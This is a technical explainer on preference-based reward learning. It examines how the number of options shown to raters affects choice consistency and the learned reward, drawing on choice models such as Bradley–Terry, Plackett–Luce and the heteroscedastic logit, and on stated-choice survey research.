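# How the number of options in a comparison affects rater accuracy and the reward learned from it

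## How rewards are learned from comparisons of two or more behaviours

Preference-based reward learning gives an AI system a goal without anyone having to write it as a formula. People watch recordings of the system's behaviour and judge which are better. A program fits a numerical score to their judgements, and the system then trains to earn a high score. Raters usually compare two recordings at a time, but some researchers show them three or more and ask for the best one or a full ranking. The number of options affects how much information a single answer can convey and may also affect how reliable that answer is.

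### Reward functions and why people judge instead of writing them

A reward function assigns a number to what an agent (a robot, a game-playing program, a language model) does in a given situation. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a thermostat with a target of 70°F receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, in this case when to turn the heater on. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. A trajectory is a recorded stretch of states and actions, and its reward is the sum of the rewards along the way.

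The thermostat's reward can be written in one line, but few interesting tasks have rewards that simple. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks whose rewards are hard to write. An engineer would have to define "clean" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

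A person can demonstrate the task instead, but only if they can do it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it. Demonstrations can also misrepresent what people want. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

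A rater could judge an agent's behaviour by scoring each recording of it, but Christiano and colleagues reported that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially when judging simulated robots.

### The learning loop

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the method into four phases that repeat:

1. The current policy, random at first, acts in its environment, and the system records trajectories.
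2. A rater compares some of them.
3. A program fits a reward function to all the answers so far.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the policy against the fitted reward, and the improved policy supplies the next trajectories.

Christiano and colleagues ran these phases in parallel. Their raters compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

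Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training matters. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, the early clips captured only part of the goal, and an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It then kept up the same volley indefinitely.

The process is much the same for language models, except that raters compare written answers instead of clips. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, as Lambert describes. Pairs remain common in robotics, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes pairwise queries as a low-effort way to learn a reward.

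### Four kinds of query

Suppose the one-legged robot is supposed to hop forward, and the system has recorded four clips. In clip A it hops forward quickly. In B it hops forward slowly, in C it stands still, and in D it falls over. The true order is A, B, C, D. A query is one question put to the rater, and the query size K is the number of clips in it. The rater can face these clips in four ways:

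- In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two clips, say A and B, and picks the better.
- In a best-of-K choice, the rater sees all four and picks only the best. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for robotics researchers, include this format alongside full rankings.
- In a ranking, the rater puts all four in order.
- In a group comparison, the rater sees two sets, say A and B against C and D, and says which set is better.

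A comparison between two groups of clips has to be converted into pairs before it can train a reward, because the usual fitting method takes pairs. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) draw max(m, n) pairs from groups of m and n clips, so that every clip appears at least once. If a rater prefers clips A and B to clips C and D, this gives two pairs, for example A over C and B over D. An earlier interface, CLRVis, used every cross-group pair, which would be four here. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried this and found that the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

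Either rule can create a preference the rater does not hold. For example, a rater may reasonably prefer the set A and C to the set B and D. If the system then pairs C with B, it records that standing still (C) is better than slow hopping (B).

*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) uses a version in which the inferred reward stays closer to the rater's answer. The rater compares two groups of trajectories. All the trajectories in a group come from the same setting of the reward, and the setting differs between the groups. The rater's single answer rules out part of the range of possible rewards.

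### The formulas that link rewards to answers

To work back from answers to rewards, a program needs an assumption about how raters choose. For pairs the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)}+e^{\beta R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that the rater prefers A to B. R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two trajectories, and e is the base of the natural logarithm, about 2.718. The number β, zero or larger, is the choice consistency: how strongly the rater's choices follow differences in reward. Bıyık and colleagues call it the rationality coefficient. (In writing on language models β often means something else, the weight of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point.)

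If clips A, B, C and D have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1, the rater picks A over B 73% of the time and A over D 95% of the time. These percentages depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change them. As the difference grows, the predicted error rate falls towards zero, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which would lower the figure for A over D to 91%.

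The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best clip, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and carries on until one is left. Write ξ₁ for the clip in first place, ξ₂ for the one in second place, and so on down to ξ_K. Then

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K)=\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_j)}}{\sum_{i=j}^{K} e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}}$$

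The large Π multiplies together one term for each place j, from first to second-last. The sum Σ in the denominator runs over the clips still available at that stage. The last place needs no term, since only one clip remains.

With the same rewards and β = 1, the rater picks A from the four with probability 0.64, then B from the remaining three with probability 0.67, then C over D with probability 0.73. The probability of getting the entire order right is the product of these, 0.31.

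A best-of-K choice uses just the first term, with j = 1. When K = 2, the first term is also the only one:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{1}\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_j)}}{\sum_{i=j}^{2} e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}}=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}+e^{\beta R(\xi_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with ξ₁ and ξ₂ in place of A and B. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) notes the same reduction.

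β runs from random choice at zero to a rater who always picks the best as it goes to infinity, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. For the choice among four clips, the chance of picking A is 25% at β = 0, 46% at 0.5, 64% at 1 and 86% at 2.

One can derive these formulas by assuming that the rater estimates each clip's reward with a small error and then picks the clip with the highest estimate. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, derive the choice formula this way, using errors that follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. The more the errors vary, the lower β is.

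In this model, adding clips to a query does not change the relative odds of choosing the existing ones. A rater with β = 1 is 2.7 times as likely to pick A as B, whether or not C and D are on the screen. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. A comparison of two clips cannot test it because there is no third option, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that with two options the property does not require the exponential form. The model depends on the property much more when queries are larger.

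Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so researchers can estimate only the product of β and the rewards from choices. They usually fix β and let the scale of the rewards vary to fit the data. Christiano and colleagues left β out of their formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

Some recent work lets β vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts it for each comparison according to how reliable the answer is likely to be, and *Asking Smarter Questions* sets it for each query according to which features the rater will probably pay attention to. Both work with pairs, so neither shows whether β should change with K. The Plackett–Luce formula as written uses the same β for every pick, from the first among four clips to the last between two.

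### Fitting the reward

Given a choice model, a reward can be fitted by finding the function that makes the recorded answers most probable. Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network this way. Bıyık and colleagues used a simpler reward, a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, and kept a probability for each possible set of weights. After each answer, they multiplied each set's probability by the chance of that answer under those weights, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. This raises the probability of the weights that best predicted the answer.

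The program can fit the Plackett–Luce formula to a whole ranking, or it can split the ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and treat each as a Bradley–Terry comparison. The four clips give six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Zhu and colleagues analyse both methods and say that InstructGPT used the second.

### How much one answer can carry

A query with N possible answers yields at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A best-of-K choice has K possible answers, and a ranking of K options has K! (K factorial, the number of ways to order K things). The table assumes that the rater must choose, with no "equally good" button, and that the system has already fixed the groups.

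| Format | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 answers, 1 bit | – | – |
| Best-of-K choice | 2 answers, 1 bit | 3 answers, 1.58 bits | 4 answers, 2 bits |
| Ranking | 2 answers, 1 bit | 6 answers, 2.58 bits | 24 answers, 4.58 bits |
| Group comparison | 2 answers, 1 bit | 2 answers, 1 bit | 2 answers, 1 bit |

Small changes to the interface can change the maximum information in each answer. Adding an "equally good" button to a pairwise comparison gives the rater three possible answers, which can carry up to 1.58 bits. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also have the rater label items as positive or negative, which raises the number of possible answers to 2K for a choice among K items and (K+1)! for a ranking of them. Kompatscher and colleagues let the rater move clips between groups. These edits carry additional information, but the method passes on only the resulting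 pairs.

The number of training pairs can overstate the amount of information in a comparison. A group comparison of four clips may produce two or four pairs, but if the groups are fixed, the rater answers only one two-way question. Ranking four clips produces six pairs, but these carry less information than six separate comparisons. Six separate answers can form 64 patterns, of which only 24 correspond to an order. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking cannot express.

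A noisy rater also provides far less information than the maximum. Suppose A and B are known to differ by one unit of reward, but each is equally likely to be the better one. A perfect rater's answer would provide one bit of information. A rater with β = 1 is right 73% of the time, so their answer provides about 0.16 bits.

Comparing clips that are too similar can also waste a query. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car learning how fast its owner would like to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph would split the range in half, but the owner couldn't tell the two speeds apart.

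Ranking four clips instead of two raises the maximum information in an answer from 1 bit to 4.58 bits, but the rater must watch and remember four clips. Lambert lists choosing between more than two options among the factors that may change people's stated preferences. If the larger comparison is harder, the rater's choices may become noisier (a lower β), and answering will probably take longer. Whether showing more clips helps depends on how much of the extra information remains after these losses.

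## What it means for a larger comparison to be harder

When raters compare four clips instead of two, they will almost certainly pick the best one less often. They may still be judging the clips just as well, because a larger query contains more wrong answers. The statement that larger comparisons are harder can mean any of three things:

- Top-choice accuracy falls as K rises. Raters pick the truly best clip in a smaller share of queries.
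- β falls as K rises. A given difference in reward has less influence on what the rater picks.
- The rater changes method. With more clips on the screen, they may skip some, use a shortcut such as picking the fastest movement, or favour whatever appears in a certain position.

Adding options to a comparison lowers top-choice accuracy even for a rater who judges exactly as well as before. Raters judge worse only if β falls or if they switch to a poorer method.

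### Accuracy when β stays the same

Suppose that one clip in a query has a reward of 1, all the others have a reward of 0, and β is 1. The formula for a best-of-K choice then gives

$$P(\text{best clip})=\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+(K-1)\,e^{0}}=\frac{e}{e+K-1}$$

The rater picks the best clip 73.1% of the time from two clips, 57.6% from three and 47.5% from four. The odds of picking the best clip over any single rival are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, in every case. With four clips, for example, the rater picks each of the other three 17.5% of the time. Accuracy falls only because the best clip has more rivals.

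The chance of a fully correct ranking drops faster as clips are added. If each clip's reward is one unit above the next, a rater with β = 1 gets the whole order right 73.1% of the time for two clips, 48.6% for three and 31.3% for four.

The drop in accuracy also depends on which clips the researcher adds. In the evenly spaced example, going from two clips to four lowers top-choice accuracy only from 73% to 64%, because the extra clips are poor and raters seldom pick them. No standard correction for K can therefore make raw accuracy comparable across comparisons of different sizes.

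Other simple measures change with K, and some improve. The table shows what a rater with β = 1 would score at each query size. "One good clip" means rewards of 1, 0, 0 and so on, and "evenly spaced" means rewards one unit apart.

| Measure | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-choice accuracy, one good clip | 73% | 58% | 48% |
| Top-choice accuracy from guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Odds of the good clip over any one rival | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
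| Fully correct ranking, evenly spaced | 73% | 49% | 31% |
| Errors across all pairs in the ranking | 27% | 22% | 18% |
| Errors on pairs one unit apart | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Same top choice on two showings, one good clip | 61% | 42% | 32% |

The error rate across all pairs falls because a longer ranking includes easier pairs, such as the best clip against the worst. From the same answers, a researcher could report that larger comparisons make raters worse (a lower share of correct rankings) or better (a lower share of wrong pairs), even though the raters have not changed.

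### Measures that allow a fair comparison

One fair measure of difficulty is β. A researcher can fit one set of rewards to all the answers and a separate β for each query size, much as survey researchers do for sets of products. All query sizes must share the same rewards, because otherwise a fall in β could show up as smaller rewards instead.

In the example with one good clip, a researcher who knows the rewards can work out β from top-choice accuracy, p:

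$$\beta=\ln\frac{p\,(K-1)}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 73% of the time with two clips has a β of 1. If the same rater is right 40% of the time with four clips, their β has fallen to 0.69 and they are judging less consistently. If they are right 50% of the time with four, their β has risen to 1.10 and they are judging slightly more consistently, even though their accuracy has dropped by 23 percentage points.

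Researchers can also compare error rates on the pairs that a larger answer implies. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use the known property that, under the Plackett–Luce model, each pair within a ranking follows the Bradley–Terry formula, whatever the length of the ranking. If a rater with β = 1 puts A above B 73% of the time when shown only those two clips, they should also do so 73% of the time when ranking four. A higher error rate on the same pair in a longer ranking would suggest that the larger query is harder. For best-of-K choices, the equivalent is to count how often the rater picked A among only the queries in which they picked A or B.

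The comparison has to use the same pairs, or pairs with the same reward gap, for the reason the table shows. It also needs a cautious margin of error, because a rater who wrongly puts clip D first in a ranking of four gets three pairs wrong through a single misjudgement. In the model, pairs with no clip in common, such as A against B and C against D, are independent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that this is an artifact. They doubt that someone ranking several copies of the same two items would judge each pair of copies afresh.

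A third measure is agreement, meaning whether a rater gives the same answer when shown the same query again. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the true reward, which helps when nobody can say which clip is best. People often change their answers. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) cites a 1997 experiment in which 11 of 12 people did not repeat their choice when they saw the same options again. Agreement on the whole answer falls as K increases even when β is fixed, so the fair test is again whether the rater orders a particular pair the same way both times.

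Agreement has two weaknesses. The first is that a rater who always picks the top-left clip will agree with themselves perfectly unless the researcher shuffles the positions. The second is that disagreement isn't always error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on psychological research suggesting that people often form a preference when someone asks for it, based on whatever is salient at that moment. On this view, a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 75% corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1 at β = 1.

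A lack of contradictions is a poor measure of a rater's judgement. If a rater with β = 1 compares three evenly spaced clips in separate pairs, about 13% of the resulting sets of answers will contain a cycle. If the same rater ranks the three clips together, a cycle is impossible, but their judgement is no better.

### Telling a noisier rater from one who changes method

A fitted β can fall because the rater is noisier or because they no longer look at all the clips. For example, a rater who faces four clips might watch only the first two and choose between them with β = 1. If the one good clip appears in a random position, it is among the first two half the time, and the rater then picks it 73% of the time, so their overall accuracy is 37%. A rater who watched all four clips and chose with β = 0.55 would have the same accuracy.

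A noisy rater and a rater who stops after two clips make different patterns of errors. The noisy rater picks each of the wrong clips about equally often, wherever they appear, and makes fewer mistakes when the best clip is much better than the others. The rater who stops after two clips never picks the third or fourth, however good it is. Shuffling the clips keeps this habit from favouring any particular clip, but it does not recover the lost accuracy. To detect the habit, a researcher has to record where each clip appeared and count the choices by position.

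In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found position effects when language models, rather than people, compared three written answers. They asked two Llama 3 models to judge answers A, B and C, then replaced C with another answer, D, and checked whether the ranking of A and B had reversed. The smaller model reversed the pair in 10.5% of cases when the replaced answer came last and in 17.0% when it came first. For the larger model, the figures were 7.1% and 13.5%.

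Random noise can also reverse a pair, so the reversals alone do not prove that the third answer influenced the judgement. But noise that followed the choice formula would not depend on that answer's position in the list.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The fair measures of β and pair errors rely on the choice formula's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, state it as an equation. For any two sets of options S and T that both contain A and B,

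$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(B\mid S)}=\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(B\mid T)}$$

Here P(A | S) is the probability of choosing A from the set S. The Plackett–Luce model satisfies this equation because the ratio always equals e raised to the power β(R(A) − R(B)), which doesn't depend on any other option. Under this assumption, a new option can still take choices away from A and B, as long as both lose the same proportion.

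The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that very similar options should break this rule. Gul and colleagues give a numerical example. A traveller who doesn't care about colour chooses a bus over a train 60% of the time. Offered the same train and three buses of different colours, they might still take a bus 60% of the time, or 20% for each bus, and the train 40% of the time. The odds between any one bus and the train would then shift from 3 to 2 for the bus to 2 to 1 for the train. The standard formula would keep the odds at 3 to 2 for each bus and predict that the traveller takes the train only 18% of the time. Economists call this the duplicates problem.

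The traveller has not become any less careful, but a researcher who fitted β in the usual way could conclude that the traveller had become much better or much worse at choosing. Suppose a rater treats near-identical clips as a single option and picks a good clip over a bad one 73% of the time, so that β is 1 for pairs. With one good clip and three near-copies of the bad one, the rater still picks the good clip 73% of the time, but the fitted β rises to 2.1. With three near-copies of the good clip and one bad clip, the rater picks one of the good clips 73% of the time, whereas the formula with β = 1 gives 89%. The fitted β is then −0.1, as if the rater slightly preferred the bad clip. Xu and colleagues produced this kind of reversal in a fitted reward, using simulated raters and queries in which three of the four answers were alike.

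Near-copies are only one way in which the set of options can affect a choice. *DeepHalo* (2026), which presents a model of such influences, describes three well-documented effects. Consider a rater torn between a robot that hops fast but wobbles and one that hops slowly but steadily:

- The decoy effect makes an option more attractive when a clearly inferior version of it is present. Adding a clip that wobbles just as much as the fast one but is slower would help the fast one.
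- The similarity effect makes an option less attractive when a similar one is present. A second fast, wobbly clip would take choices mainly from the first.
- The compromise effect favours an option that lies between extremes. A moderately fast, moderately steady clip would gain from being shown alongside a reckless one and one that barely moves.

None of these can occur when the rater sees only two clips. Unlike noise, they push choices in a consistent direction, so collecting more answers does not average them out.

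### An experiment with near-duplicate trajectories

Trajectories are especially prone to the duplicates problem because a robot can vary a movement slightly, producing many nearly identical recordings. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's choices between trajectories follow the standard formula when some options are near-copies.

Eighty people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and three were excluded for failing an attention check. Participants chose a path across a grid. The path was supposed to be short and avoid an obstacle in the middle. The control group saw one path that went left around the obstacle, a mirror image that went right, and a longer one straight through it, which served as the attention check. The other group saw the same three paths plus two more on the right, with the same length, colour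 and number of turns as the original right-hand path.

In the control group, 47.5% of participants chose the left path. The experimenters used this figure to predict what the other group would do, so they did not need to know how much people valued each path. Under the standard formula, each of the three right-hand paths should attract people as strongly as the single one did, which gives the left path a share of

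$$\frac{47.5}{47.5+3\times 52.5}=23\%$$

The alternative model, called LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the amount of similar material in the set:

$$P(\xi)\propto\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')}$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", ξ is a trajectory, and s(ξ, ξ′) measures its similarity to trajectory ξ′. The sum includes ξ itself. For the prediction, Bobu and colleagues assigned a total similarity of one to the left path and three to each path on the right. The three right-hand paths together then have the weight of a single path, and the left path's predicted share remains 47.5%.

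Of the 37 people who saw the extra paths, 41% chose the left one. This differed significantly from the 23% that the standard formula predicted (p < 0.05; chance would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty), but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). Both models predicted an even split among the three right-hand paths, but participants tended to favour one of them.

The evidence against the standard formula is weaker than the reported test suggests. The test treated the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it came from only 40 people. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08. The task was also much simpler than rating videos, since participants could see every path at once on a still image. The result fits Debreu's objection, but the experiment needs to be repeated with more people and realistic clips.

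The experiment tests whether the formula describes how people choose. It does not show whether people judge worse with more options. The number of paths rose from three to five, but the left and right paths were equally good, so neither choice was an error. If the formula fails in this way, researchers measuring the effect of K need to keep near-copies out of their queries or use a model that allows for them.

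### Difficulty that does not come from query size

A comparison of two clips can be harder than a comparison of four. If the two clips differ by 0.1 units of reward, a rater with β = 1 picks the better one 52.5% of the time. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) also notes that people's answers may be noisy or inconsistent when the reward gap is small. The Bradley–Terry formula already accounts for this noise, so the noise does not imply a lower β.

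The best two options in a larger query tend to be closer in reward, unless the researcher prevents it. If the system draws clips at random with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 3, the average gap between the best clip and the runner-up is 1 with two clips, 0.75 with three and 0.6 with four. A study that compares random pairs with random groups of four therefore changes both the size of the query and the gap between the best two clips.

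Clips can also look alike even when their rewards differ. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, argue that people rank such clips less reliably. This becomes a problem as learning proceeds, because a method that searches near the current best behaviour produces increasingly similar clips. They therefore generate many candidates, sort them into K clusters and show the rater the centre of each. In simulations, the clips chosen this way had higher average reward than those chosen by either alternative they tried. But the simulated raters' errors depended only on reward differences, so the simulations could not test whether visual similarity also causes errors. An experiment on query size also has to account for the stage of learning. If raters see pairs early in training and groups of four later, the later queries may be harder simply because the robot's behaviour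 has become more uniform.

Longer clips give the rater more to watch and remember. Four two-second clips take eight seconds to play one after another, but two ten-second clips take twenty. To separate the effect of the number of clips from that of viewing time, a researcher would have to vary the number and length of the clips independently.

Comparisons can also be harder when criteria conflict, as when one clip is faster and the other safer. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 25 people such choices. In one task, a delivery robot was supposed to avoid asphalt roads, but participants also knew that crossing grass might use more energy. Everyone compared two trajectories at a time, and only the method of generating the pairs varied. On a seven-point scale of how easy it was to choose, the median ratings for the three methods were 6.0, 4.5 and 5.0. Participants also reported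 the lowest mental workload for the pairs they found easiest. These results don't measure error rates, but they show that perceived difficulty can change considerably while K stays at two.

Raters can take shortcuts with pairs too. Tripathi and colleagues had language models compare two written answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its facts. The models switched their preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. To blame a shortcut on the number of options, a researcher therefore has to show that raters take it more often when they compare four options than when they compare two.

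## Evidence from surveys on the number of options and the consistency of choices

Economists have measured for decades how the number of options affects β, mostly in surveys about products, journeys and public policies. In a stated-choice survey, people choose among options that the researcher describes by a few attributes, such as price and travel time. The researcher then infers from the choices how much people value each attribute, much as a program infers a reward. *Essays on Choice Modeling* (Contu, 2013) reviews this research and traces it to a 1931 experiment in which one person answered 256 pairwise comparisons. Later researchers varied the number of options and checked whether choices became noisier.

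### A choice formula in which the noise can vary

Most of these researchers use the heteroscedastic logit, a version of the best-of-K formula in which β can differ from one question to the next. ("Heteroscedastic" means "with unequal variance".) Danthurebandara, Yu and Vandebroek, in *Effect of choice complexity on design efficiency in conjoint choice experiments*, give a form equivalent to

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{\beta(C_S)\,V_i}}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{\beta(C_S)\,V_j}}$$

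Here V_i is the value of option i to the person choosing, which corresponds to the reward of a trajectory. C_S measures how complex the set S is. It can be just the number of options, or also reflect how many attributes each option has and how much they differ. Economists usually write μ instead of β and call it the scale factor.

Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, derive the formula from the same Gumbel-distributed errors in perceived value that underlie the ordinary choice formula. The variance of these errors is π²/(6β²), so halving β quadruples it. Multiplying all the perceived values in a set by that set's β does not change which one is highest, so the person still picks the same option, but it gives the errors the same variance in every set. The ordinary choice formula then applies, with βV in place of V.

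The formula can separate noise from preferences because a change in β affects every attribute by the same factor. Suppose commuters choose between routes that differ in time and fare. When they see two routes at a time, the fitted value of a route falls by 0.10 for each extra minute and by 0.50 for each extra dollar. When they see five routes, the figures are 0.05 and 0.25. Both have halved, so a minute is still worth 20 cents, and the change counts as a halving of β in the model. If the figures for five routes were 0.05 and 0.50, a minute would be worth only 10 cents. A change in β alone could not produce that, so the commuters would have to care less about time, or give it less attention, when they see more routes.

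The researcher sets β to 1 for one set size and estimates it for the others, holding preferences fixed. Swait and Adamowicz also assumed that everyone in a survey had the same tastes, and they warn that some of the apparent noise may be disagreement between people.

Assuming that β never changes is also risky. *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research* reports an experiment on this problem and concludes that researchers should model the noise carefully, because a difference in noise between two conditions can look like a difference in preferences.

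### What happens to β as options are added

Most of the studies that measured β found that it rose and then fell as the number of options increased from two. If larger comparisons simply made people less careful, β would fall steadily instead.

DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing choice sets for stated preference methods*, studied choices about nature reserves and tourism in Guatemala and Costa Rica. According to Contu, one of their surveys offered two to seven options and another offered six to nine. Choices were most consistent when there were three options. This result must come from the first survey, since only that one included sets that small.

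In *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) varied the number of questions in a consumer survey and the number of options per question. Contu gives the ranges as 1 to 20 questions and 3 to 12 options. Choices were most consistent with six questions and five options. Choosing nothing counted as an option, so five options probably means four products.

In *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005) asked people in Chile to choose between journeys that differed in travel time and cost. They varied five features of the survey at once: the number of options, the number of attributes, the number of values each attribute could take, the range of those values, and the number of questions. All five affected β. Contu reports that the number of attributes had the largest effect,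 followed by the number of options, and that the number of questions had the smallest.

In *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015) varied the same five features in a survey on land-use changes, and again all five affected the noise. In *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues (2010) ran a similar study in the UK and found smaller effects than they had expected. Some of their more complex designs produced a higher β, and they concluded that people coped well with many options.

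| Study | Subject | β as options increase | Most consistent at |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeShazo and Fermo | Nature reserves and tourism | Rises, then falls | 3 options |
| Chung and colleagues | Consumer choices | Rises, then falls | 5 options |
| Caussade and colleagues | Journeys in Chile | Rises, then falls | – |
| Meyerhoff and colleagues | Land use | Rises, then falls | – |
| Chintakayala and colleagues | UK survey | Little effect; higher in some complex designs | – |

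Contu's review gives the shape of the curve, but not its peak, for the study by Caussade and colleagues and for what appears to be an earlier version of the land-use study. Contu also cites a 2003 transport study in which Arentze and colleagues found no significant difference in noise between two options and three.

The turning points are less certain than the general pattern. Researchers usually find them by fitting a quadratic curve, such as

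$$\beta(K)=e^{\theta_1 K+\theta_2 K^2}$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are numbers estimated from the choices. If θ₁ is positive and θ₂ is negative, β is highest at K = −θ₁/(2θ₂). The curve can bend only once, so a β that rises and then levels off may appear to have a peak. The position of that peak can also depend on the largest sets in the survey, even if the researcher is mainly interested in the difference between two options and four.

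Dropout can also distort the results. Meyerhoff and colleagues found that participants were more likely to abandon the survey when it offered five options. If the least patient participants left, those who remained may have been more careful than the original group, which would make the estimate of β for five options too high.

Even where β rises with the number of options, people may pick the best option less often. If one option's reward is 1 higher than that of each other option, a person with β = 1 for two options would need a β of 1.69 to be as accurate with three. None of the turning points shows that β rises by that much.

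### Closeness between options

Swait and Adamowicz measured complexity with entropy, a single number that reflects both how many options there are and how evenly matched they are:

$$H=-\sum_{i\in S} Q_i \ln Q_i$$

Q_i is the share of choices that option i would receive if β were 1. Entropy is zero when everyone would choose the same option and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all options are equally popular. Two equally popular options have an entropy of 0.69, and four have 1.39. But if one of four options would receive 97% of choices and the others 1% each, the entropy is only 0.17, so by this measure that choice is simpler than an even choice between two.

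They applied the measure to ten data sets containing between 567 and 13,955 choices. Four covered real decisions, such as which yoghurt people bought and how they travelled to work in São Paulo. The other six came from surveys on subjects such as orange juice, campsites and moose hunting. Entropy had a significant effect on the noise in eight of the ten data sets. In four of these, the noise was greatest at moderate entropy. In the other four, it fell steadily as entropy rose, so people chose more consistently when the options were more evenly matched.

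These results concern a different question from the studies in which β first rises with the number of options, despite seeming to contradict them. Within each of the six surveys, every question had the same number of options, so entropy varied only because some sets were more evenly matched than others. The estimates in Swait and Adamowicz's paper show the most noise in the middle of the curve, and Danthurebandara and colleagues describe the same shape, but Contu's review describes the least noise there.

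Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people try harder when a choice is difficult, or that noise matters less when the options are alike. Careless mistakes could also explain part of the pattern. A few would lower the fitted β in easy questions but barely change it in close ones, where the formula already predicts many errors.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) addresses the difficulty that people may choose inconsistently either because two options are almost equally good or because one is better but the two are hard to compare. In a model with a fixed β, small differences in value account for all the inconsistency. The heteroscedastic logit allows for both causes, but only to the extent that the researcher has a good measure of complexity.

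The number of options is an imperfect measure of how hard a question feels. In *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, people rated the difficulty of each choice they made in a survey about health risks. The usual measures of complexity did not fully explain their ratings, which also depended on how similar the options were in value and on limits to people's mental resources.

### Why more options might help before they hurt

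Economists explain the rise in β by matching, meaning that people are more likely to find an option they clearly want when a survey offers more alternatives. With only one or two, they may find none that suits them and answer half-heartedly. Contu cites a study by Rolfe and Bennett in which adding an alternative greatly reduced the number of people who chose the status quo every time. In another study, Burton and Rigby let people decide whether to see three, four or six options. Those who asked for four or six generally chose more consistently, although they may have been more careful or more interested to begin with.

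Researchers usually attribute the later fall in β to mental load. In Swait and Adamowicz's theory, people have a limited amount of effort to divide among all their decisions. If they make no effort, every option looks the same to them and they choose at random. More effort makes the differences clearer, but complex sets take more effort to tell the options apart. People may therefore work harder as a question becomes more difficult, until the extra effort no longer seems worthwhile.

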